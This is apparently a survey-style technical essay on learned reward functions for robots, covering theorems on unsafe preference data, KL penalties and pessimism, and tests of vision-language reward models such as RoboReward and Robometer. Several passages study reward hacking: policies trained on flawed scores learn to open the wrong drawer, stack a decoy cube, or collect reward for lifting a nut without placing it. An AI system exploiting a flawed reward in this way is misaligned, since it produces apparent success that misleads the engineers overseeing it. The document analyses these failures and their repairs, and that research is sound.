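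Some tasks have no safe data distribution. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose states and actions never overlap, then in any dataset at least one of them has a share of ε or less. When ε is 0.01, 100 such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues think this is fairly common for chatbots, because a chatbot can phrase a harmful answer in many styles. If a robot arm always starts from the same position, the policies would have to differ from the first movement onward, which is possible because joint commands are continuous.

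Even a modest overestimate of one state's reward can do harm, because the robot may be able to stay in that state. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the learned reward is correct except at one state on the way to the goal, where it is a twentieth of the goal's reward. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a long time away from both states. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and each round trip takes 50 steps, for an average of 2 per step. Waiting at the intermediate state gives 5 per step, so the agent never goes on to the goal. Rahtz and colleagues' sketched rewards similarly gave more reward for standing beside an apple than for eating it.

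### Charging the policy for leaving the data

Engineers often regularise the policy by penalising it for moving away from a reference policy. Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data cover everything and the error is small enough, the optimised policy has less regret than the reference, unless the reference was already the best policy with the penalty included. But they also prove that for any fixed penalty strength, data that contain too little of the worst behaviour are still unsafe. The same holds for a KL penalty when people compare behaviour sampled from the reference policy and every state has some bad action that the reference rarely takes.

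For the plate-stacking arm, let the reference policy choose actions in the same proportions as the data, which gives it a regret of 0.08. A penalty of strength λ subtracts λ times the KL divergence from those proportions. The best policies under the penalised reward are then:

| Penalty strength λ | Learned reward for throwing | Expected error | Plates thrown | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.0015 | 100% | 1.00 |
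| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.0015 | 18% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0015 | 0.2% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.009 | 76% | 0.78 |

With λ = 1, the arm does slightly better than the reference when the learned reward for throwing is 1.5. When that reward is 9, the same penalty fails, even though the expected error is still below 1%. These figures also assume that the program knows the divergence exactly, but Tien and colleagues could only estimate it.

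### Data that cover one good policy

Training data can't realistically cover every action a robot could take. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that data covering one good policy can be enough if the robot relies less on reward estimates that the data barely support.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fit weights approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but only along directions in which the compared options differed. In the wiping data, the two options in each comparison differed by the same amount in dirt as in strokes. More comparisons therefore reduce the error in the sum of the two weights, w₁ + w₂, but only the overall limit on the size of the weights constrains their difference, w₁ − w₂.

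Zhu and colleagues construct a choice among four actions in which optimising the best-fit reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons there are. A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose actions A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, and people compare A with B 10,000 times but A with C only once. The Bradley-Terry formula gives C a 38% chance of winning that single comparison. If C wins, the best fit puts it as far above A as the limit on the weights allows, and the robot chooses C, losing 0.5 of true reward. The average loss is therefore 0.38 × 0.5, or 0.19, and more comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

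A pessimistic robot subtracts a margin from each reward estimate, and the margin is larger where there are fewer relevant comparisons. Suppose for simplicity that the margin is 4/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, and that the fit can put C at most 2 above A. With B as the zero point, A scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and C scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the robot chooses A.

The robot would also choose A if C were in fact the best action. Zhu and colleagues guarantee that the loss relative to any chosen policy is at most the estimation error multiplied by a measure of how poorly the comparisons cover that policy. If they cover a good policy well, the robot does nearly as well as that policy. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that an optimiser using lower confidence bounds loses performance only by underestimating the good policy. Overestimates elsewhere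 do no harm as long as the margin is large enough to cancel them.

Pessimism would limit the wiping robot to strokes that remove one gram each. This would keep the robot from rubbing a clean patch, but also from discovering long strokes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' worst-case planner had the same drawback.

Robots usually learn from comparisons of whole trajectories, which makes good coverage harder to achieve. If the policy that made the data takes the right action half the time at each of ten steps, every right action is common, but only one attempt in 1,024 gets all ten right. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses lower bounds to show that learning from such comparisons needs a different coverage condition from ordinary reinforcement learning. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee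 that requires the data to cover only the individual steps of one good policy well, provided the answers also meet conditions on how clearly they identify the reward.

The exact pessimistic method is hard to apply to a neural reward. Zhu and colleagues regard penalties for leaving a reference policy as a practical approximation, and their analysis gives a reason for using them. Javed and colleagues apply the same principle when they hedge over 20 sampled rewards.

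Instead of avoiding poorly covered behaviour, people can label it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study where to spend a limited number of labels before optimising a reward under a KL penalty. Their application is language models, but the mathematics applies to any finite set of outputs. The loss from using the corrected reward is at most

(1 / (2λ)) × coverage factor × variance of the reward's error on the labelled distribution

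where the coverage factor is large if the optimised policy could favour outputs that the labels rarely reach. They recommend sampling from the policy that the current reward would produce, with extra weight on its rarer outputs.

Their formulas show how many labels this can save. Suppose the reward overrates 100 kinds of bad output, which together make up 0.1% of what the original policy produces. Suppose also that each label corrects only the output it describes, and that optimisation is strong enough to expose the errors. With 71,000 labels on the original policy's outputs, there is at least a 95% probability that the optimised policy still produces bad outputs more than 10% of the time. With about 1,540 labels from the recommended distribution, there is at least a 95% probability that the rate falls below the original 0.1%. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance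 of the current one, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say people usually cannot verify.

### Rewards that leave something out

Better data could in principle have corrected the wiping and plate-stacking rewards. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a reward that no amount of data can correct, because its inputs leave out some of the things people value.

In this model, the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. The attributes compete for a limited resource, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot's reward rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and the robot eventually maximizes this reward.

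If the process converges, every attribute that the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

Their example is a website that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, so true utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. With zero as the lowest value, optimisation could go like this:

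| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Learned reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first because revenue and engagement started low, so an engineer who checked early would see only improvement.

The main theorem is that, for any level of utility, optimisation ends below that level if an ignored attribute can fall far enough. It applies when moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns for the resource it uses. If the ignored attributes can fall only slightly, the loss may be small.

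A robot task fits this model only if the listed features compete with the missing one. Torque in Reacher may fit, since larger torques can bring the fingertip to the target sooner. Spilled food fits less clearly, because an arm can probably bring a full spoon to the mouth about as well as an empty one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two ways to avoid this problem. If the robot holds every ignored attribute constant, any gain in its reward is a real gain, but it's hard to hold constant an attribute nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can update the reward as the robot works, so that it counts the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the reward. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state, under further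 assumptions about the shape of the utility and the constraint.

### Applying the theorems to a particular robot

Fluri and colleagues prove worst-case results. They call data unsafe if even one bad reward fits the data, however unlikely training is to produce that reward. A network trained on the plate-stacking data might well give throwing a low value because it has learned that gentle handling is better. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, and leave open how many observed failures their theorems explain. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that any misspecification, however small, permits a catastrophic reward, but they describe the one in their proof as not particularly natural.

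The guarantee for pessimism depends on a different assumption, that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features supplied. If the robot has no feature for spilled food, the margin shrinks as comparisons accumulate even though the reward stays wrong. A pessimistic robot could then be confident about a bad policy that the data cover well. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) partly relaxes the assumption by allowing the true reward to include an unknown part that depends on the situation but not on the action, such as how difficult a particular table is to clean. Fitting the differences between actions cancels that part, whereas fitting absolute scores can leave an error that more data do not remove. The model must still be able to represent the part that depends on the action.

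None of these theorems gives the probability that a particular arm will fail. Fluri and colleagues did find a set of linear inequalities that tests exactly whether data are safe when the policy is not regularised. But an engineer would need the true reward and a full description of how the environment responds to actions to write them down, and with both could optimise the true reward directly.

Even if we knew a robot's regret, we could not tell whether the robot does harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that a scale from best to worst cannot separate a disappointing result from a damaging one, and proposes comparing the outcome with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. If the best policy earns 100 and the worst −100, a regret of 0.6 means a true reward of −20. Deploying the robot then does harm if leaving it switched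 off would earn 0, but is an improvement if leaving it off would earn −60.

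## Tests of general-purpose visual reward models

Each learned reward in the older experiments served one task, so every new task needed new feedback. A general-purpose visual reward model scores a video of almost any robot against a written instruction such as "open the middle drawer". Most of these models start from a vision-language model (VLM), a large network trained on images and text from the internet. Researchers hope this training lets the model recognize an open drawer without any robot data. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 114 such methods in November.

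### What people supply and what programs generate

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to grade a finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of their videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations. These show success, so each gets a 5. To get lower grades from the same videos, they had a chain of language models write new instructions that the robot had fulfilled only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, the new instruction might be to clean the pot, with a grade of 1. They also used a program to cut successful videos short. Real failures came from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies on tasks of their own choice and score each attempt from 0 to 100.

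Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built Robometer on the same family of VLMs and trained it on more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. It estimates progress at each frame, the probability of success, and which of two videos better fulfils the instruction. The progress labels are based on elapsed time, so the halfway point of a demonstration counts as 50% progress. Programs also labelled the comparisons, so nobody had to watch two clips and choose. The programs ranked a demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task, a video of the requested task above a video of another task, and a video that runs forwards above one that partly runs backwards.

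The tests below also cover four other systems. ReWiND is a smaller network that also learns to predict progress by using elapsed time as the label. GVL gives a general VLM shuffled frames from a video and asks it how complete the task is in each. Robo-Dopamine estimates how much progress lies between two frames. Demo2Reward rewrites the instruction and leaves the VLM unchanged.

| Model | What people supplied | What programs generated |
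|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | Demonstrations, scores for RoboArena attempts | Mismatched instructions and shortened videos, with grades |
| Robometer | Demonstrations, failed attempts, some progress scores | Most progress labels, all comparisons, reversed videos |
| ReWiND | Demonstrations | Progress labels, altered videos that stand for failures |
| GVL | A prompt | Progress estimates, without training on robots |
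| Robo-Dopamine | Demonstrations, with key moments marked | Progress between pairs of frames |
| Demo2Reward | 3 to 10 demonstrations, with success labels | A more detailed instruction |

Researchers test these models either by comparing their scores on fixed recordings with human judgments or by training a policy on the scores and watching what the robot does.

### Agreement with people on recordings

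Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,831 examples, each with a human-checked grade. The larger version of RoboReward, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.665 of a grade on average, the smallest error among 22 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.691. The benchmark may have favoured GPT-5 mini, because that model had filtered the generated examples and the annotators saw its reasoning.

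Without the generated failures, the average error of the smaller version of RoboReward rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But on the RoboArena part of the benchmark, where robots had really failed, the error was 0.806 with generated failures and 0.797 without. The generated failures therefore helped mainly on test examples that were generated the same way. Lee and colleagues instead argue for including them because RoboArena covers only one kind of robot.

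They also describe three errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics. It gave 5 out of 5 to an arm that had missed a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to an arm that had opened it. It also gave 5 out of 5 for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the gripper was still holding the monkey in the air. When the researchers asked for a detailed description of the closed-drawer video, the model described the objects on the table accurately but filled in how such a scene usually ends, with fingers closing around the handle and pulling.

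Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine with RoboArena's human evaluators. They added up each model's scores over a video and counted how often the totals ranked two attempts at a task in the same order as the evaluator did. The models agreed with the evaluators on 72 to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, in the low-to-mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and 52 to 62% for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%. A total also depends on how long a video lasts and how early the score rises, so some of the disagreement may come from adding up the scores.

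In one video, a robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it on a table without hitting a bowl, but the reward models' scores keep rising after the lid hits the bowl. In another, a robot spills some nuts outside a plate while pouring them from a cup, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND rise throughout the spill. Tian and colleagues explain that the models give too much weight to signs of progress, which usually accompany success in their training data.

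The November survey includes a larger test of this. Liang, Lin and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, and annotators marked when each condition of a task became true and when it stopped being true. If a robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, a correct score has to drop. None of the 27 models detected such setbacks reliably. RoboReward's smaller version detected 4% of them and Robometer 26%. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on a measure that weighs rises and setbacks equally. When it compared two frames at a time, it detected 36% of setbacks, and about two thirds of the setbacks it reported were false alarms.

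General-purpose VLMs detected dropped objects better than objects put in the wrong place. A drop is visibly a setback, but a neat placement in the wrong spot looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.

This weakness doesn't show up in value-order correlation, a popular measure of how closely a model's scores follow the order of frames in successful videos. A program that ignores the images and reports only the elapsed time gets a perfect 1.000, higher than any of the models.

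Scores for whole attempts were more useful. When several attempts at a task were completed to different degrees, the three best models gave the most complete attempt the top score at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. This is good enough to help select recordings for training, where no optimization process searches for attempts that the model overrates.

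### Recordings of failure

Tian and colleagues argue that laboratories should publish recordings of failed, clumsy and dangerous attempts instead of discarding them. To test whether such recordings help, they added examples to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures alone made little difference. Descriptions with videos raised GVL's agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as pushing and placing. When the examples also included a score for every moment of the failed attempt, agreement rose by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

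Those moment-by-moment scores came from GVL, not from people. The researchers asked GVL ten times to score a pair of attempts, kept the scores whose totals favored the attempt the human had chosen, and used the losing attempt's scores as the example. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks for which nobody has collected failures.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested how well versions of Robometer trained in different ways ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts in scenes absent from the training data. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed recordings added as well. If there were no ties, 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs were in the right order.

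Tian and colleagues answer several objections to collecting examples of robot failures. The accidents that VLMs have already seen on the internet rarely show which robot behaviour a person would reject. Cameras cannot record force or touch, but people could judge the same attempts without that information. Even if a model reports its uncertainty, data that contain only successes do not show how often it would approve a failure. Engineers could instead write exact rules for success, but such rules have been hard to extend to the variety of an ordinary home.

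The objection about cameras is still partly valid. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may miss a failure caused by contact forces or an unstable grasp until its effects become visible.

A training set with many failures may also leave out the kind that matters. Robometer's training set contains many failed attempts and many videos paired with the wrong instruction, but these may not include near misses, such as a robot opening the wrong drawer while doing almost everything else right.

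### When a policy trains on the scores

Lee and colleagues trained a real WidowX arm with rewards from a person, from RoboReward and from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. They tested each policy 20 times per task:

| Reward | Toy placed on towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person's judgment | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

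The order matches the models' accuracy on the benchmark. In three simulated tasks, the researchers also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success rate of the policy trained with it. They concluded that accuracy on recordings is an effective guide to how well a reward will work in training.

The Robometer paper reports a more specific problem with RoboReward. When used to train a policy to pick up a requested object, RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong one. Each false success ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, but reached 85% with Robometer.

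*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, and a VLM judged from video whether it had succeeded. During training, the predicted reward rose while the true success rate stayed at zero in all five runs. The VLM often reported success as soon as the arm had picked up the nut, so the policy could collect reward without placing it.

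Their remedy, Demo2Reward, starts from a few successful demonstrations. It cuts each one off at every possible moment, so that most of the resulting clips end before the task is complete. A second VLM then proposes more detailed instructions, and the program keeps those that maximise

share of incomplete clips correctly rejected + 0.01 × share of complete clips correctly accepted

Because the second term has a small weight, false successes count about a hundred times as heavily as missed ones. In a task where the arm had to pick up and place a can, the VLM accepted 26.1% of incomplete clips as successes with the original instruction. With the new one it accepted none, but it also accepted only 68.8% of complete clips, down from 100%. One of the instructions found for another task described a blue stick as red, which apparently matched how the VLM interpreted the images.

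These error rates come from the three demonstrations that the program used to choose the instruction, so they don't show how often it fails on new behaviour. The policies' results do give evidence about that, and they were better with Demo2Reward than with the original instruction on both simulated and real robots. With Demo2Reward, a real arm learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as with a hand-written test of success. Gumbsch and colleagues also tried RoboReward, which had been trained only on videos of real robots, on four simulated tasks, and it led to no meaningful success on any of them.

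### Success and the wrong drawer rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on Robometer's scores and used the simulator to measure exactly which objects the robot moved. A rising success rate would not have revealed any of what they found in October.

The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. An unsuccessful attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres further. The initial policy, trained by imitation, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

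Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts. Robometer received eight frames from an attempt, and its estimated probability of success at the last frame was the reward. As a control, other policies started from the same point and trained in the same way on a true reward, the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs for Robometer and the true reward and three for the others:

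| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The change in wrong-drawer failures under the true reward was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference from Robometer was 9.2 ± 3.8 points. Only the reward differed, so the policy search cannot explain the extra failures.

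The published recipe for Robometer combines progress scores with a rule that ends an attempt once the probability of success passes 0.6. In a related experiment on the drawer task, that rule would have stopped 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of successes.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
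|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 10 of the 120 trials to 29. The wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than with the true reward, though the uncertainty is wide, from about 4 to 25 points. Success rose under both rewards, so someone who tracked only success would have thought Robometer was an improvement.

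### How an accuracy of 0.85 hid the failure

Robometer also passed an ordinary accuracy check on the initial policy's attempts. Luo and colleagues measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Of the 424 failed attempts, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 failed in some other way, usually by making little progress. Robometer separated successes from those other failures with an AUROC of 0.914. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures, it was only 0.539. The overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

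(72 / 424) × 0.539 + (352 / 424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Wrong-drawer failures make up 17% of the weight in the overall AUROC, so a reward model that can't tell them from successes at all barely lowers its score. In the study that started from a second policy, Robometer ranked most of these failures above successes, but its AUROC across all attempts was still 0.813.

When Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It recognised that a drawer was being opened but did not connect the instruction to a particular drawer.

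### Which behaviour becomes more common

The increase in wrong-drawer failures follows from a formula for optimisation under a KL penalty, the charge for moving away from the initial policy. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy changes the probability of each attempt like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

Adding up all attempts with the same outcome gives

new share = old share × (average of exp(score / λ) for that outcome) / (average of exp(score / λ) for all attempts)

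When λ is large, optimisation is weak and exp(score / λ) is close to 1 + score / λ. The formula then becomes, approximately,

new share / old share ≈ 1 + (outcome's average score − overall average score) / λ

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the attempts it competes with, even if successful attempts score higher.

On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. The other failures must then have averaged about 0.18. Suppose every attempt scored exactly the average for its outcome, and λ were 0.5:

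| Outcome | Share before | exp(score / 0.5) | Share from the formula | Measured share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 3.6 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 3.4 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 1.4 | 47% | 48% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, while attempts that achieve little become rarer. The formula only approximates the real training, which can also produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed, but the changes in individual attempts were consistent with it. In the study with the second starting policy, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes after training on Robometer, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

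Stronger optimisation makes the outcome depend more on the highest-scoring attempts. In that study, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest opened the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues saw the effect of this in a simpler set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences fed to an unchanged policy. One training method concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, and in both runs wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and success fell.

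### A prediction made before training

The rule needs only attempts by the initial policy, so the researchers could test it in advance. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores of those two outcomes.

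Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position, whichever cube it was. Position mattered more than the small difference in colour, much as colour had overridden size in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. When the target was in the first position and a nearly red decoy in the second, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacking the target 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make the wrong stack more common there, but not in two other arrangements:

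| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the first arrangement, training on the true reward eliminated wrong stacks, which shows that a policy could learn that task. In the other two arrangements, Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. In the third, the policy chose a single position for both decoys, and Robometer's lower scores for the clearly blue decoy led it to favour the target.

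The rule was right in all nine of the paper's main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. Applying it takes some judgment about which outcomes compete. In the second arrangement, wrong stacks probably still scored above the average of all attempts, most of which stacked nothing. Comparing them with that average would then have led to a wrong prediction of an increase.

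Using the rule as a check before training requires a person or a simulator to label only 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, compared with the 5,040 attempts used in a full training run. But whoever runs the check has to know which failure to look for.

### Putting the other objects back

The repair removes the credit a robot gets for moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, a program copies the final scene, returns those objects to their original positions and renders new images for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer back in its original position and the middle drawer still closed.

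This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, so the rule no longer predicted an increase. After training, success had risen by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures had risen by 1.9 points, about the same as with the true reward. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared.

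Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help. Cancelling the reward whenever an unnamed object moved did not help either, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a list of the objects named in the instruction and a simulator that can reset individual objects. It can also hide damage. If the arm knocked over a glass that wasn't named in the instruction, the new images would show the glass upright, so the reward could not penalise the accident.

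Luo and colleagues also recommend training reward models on harder examples, in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. Robometer's comparisons between different tasks had included many wrong instructions, but the model could probably rule out most of them by recognising the action or the setting.

### What scale and pretraining have changed

Pretraining has removed much of the work that the older image classifiers required, and some of their errors. Each of those classifiers learned one task and could misclassify images unlike any that people had labelled. Robometer, which uses a pretrained VLM, can guide training in rooms absent from its training data. Replacing the VLM with a 500-million-parameter network without such pretraining reduced Kendall's τ from 0.64 to 0.01.

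Making the models larger has helped less. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that larger versions of a model were about as good as smaller ones at distinguishing progress from setbacks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Robo-Dopamine 2.0 scored 0.483 with 4 billion parameters and 0.476 with 8 billion. The larger version of RoboReward did better than the smaller one on RoboReward's own benchmark, but in Robometer's tests it was slightly worse at ranking attempts, with a τ of 0.47 against 0.50.

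The remaining errors now more often involve behavior that looks right. A pretrained model is less likely to reward an arm for flailing, but it may reward one that skillfully opens the wrong drawer, or keep the score high after the robot undoes its work. More capable policies will probably produce more of these errors, since they less often fail by making no progress.

Limited camera views, one of the oldest causes of failure, also remain a problem. In 2017, people rewarded a simulated hand that only appeared to hold an object because the camera could not show the gap between them. None of the 27 models in the November test could report that a view showed too little to judge the task. Most of the models that compared pairs of frames reported progress even when the views contained no evidence about the task. Extra cameras helped models built to take several views, and raised the score of the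 8-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine 2.0 from 0.476 to 0.563.
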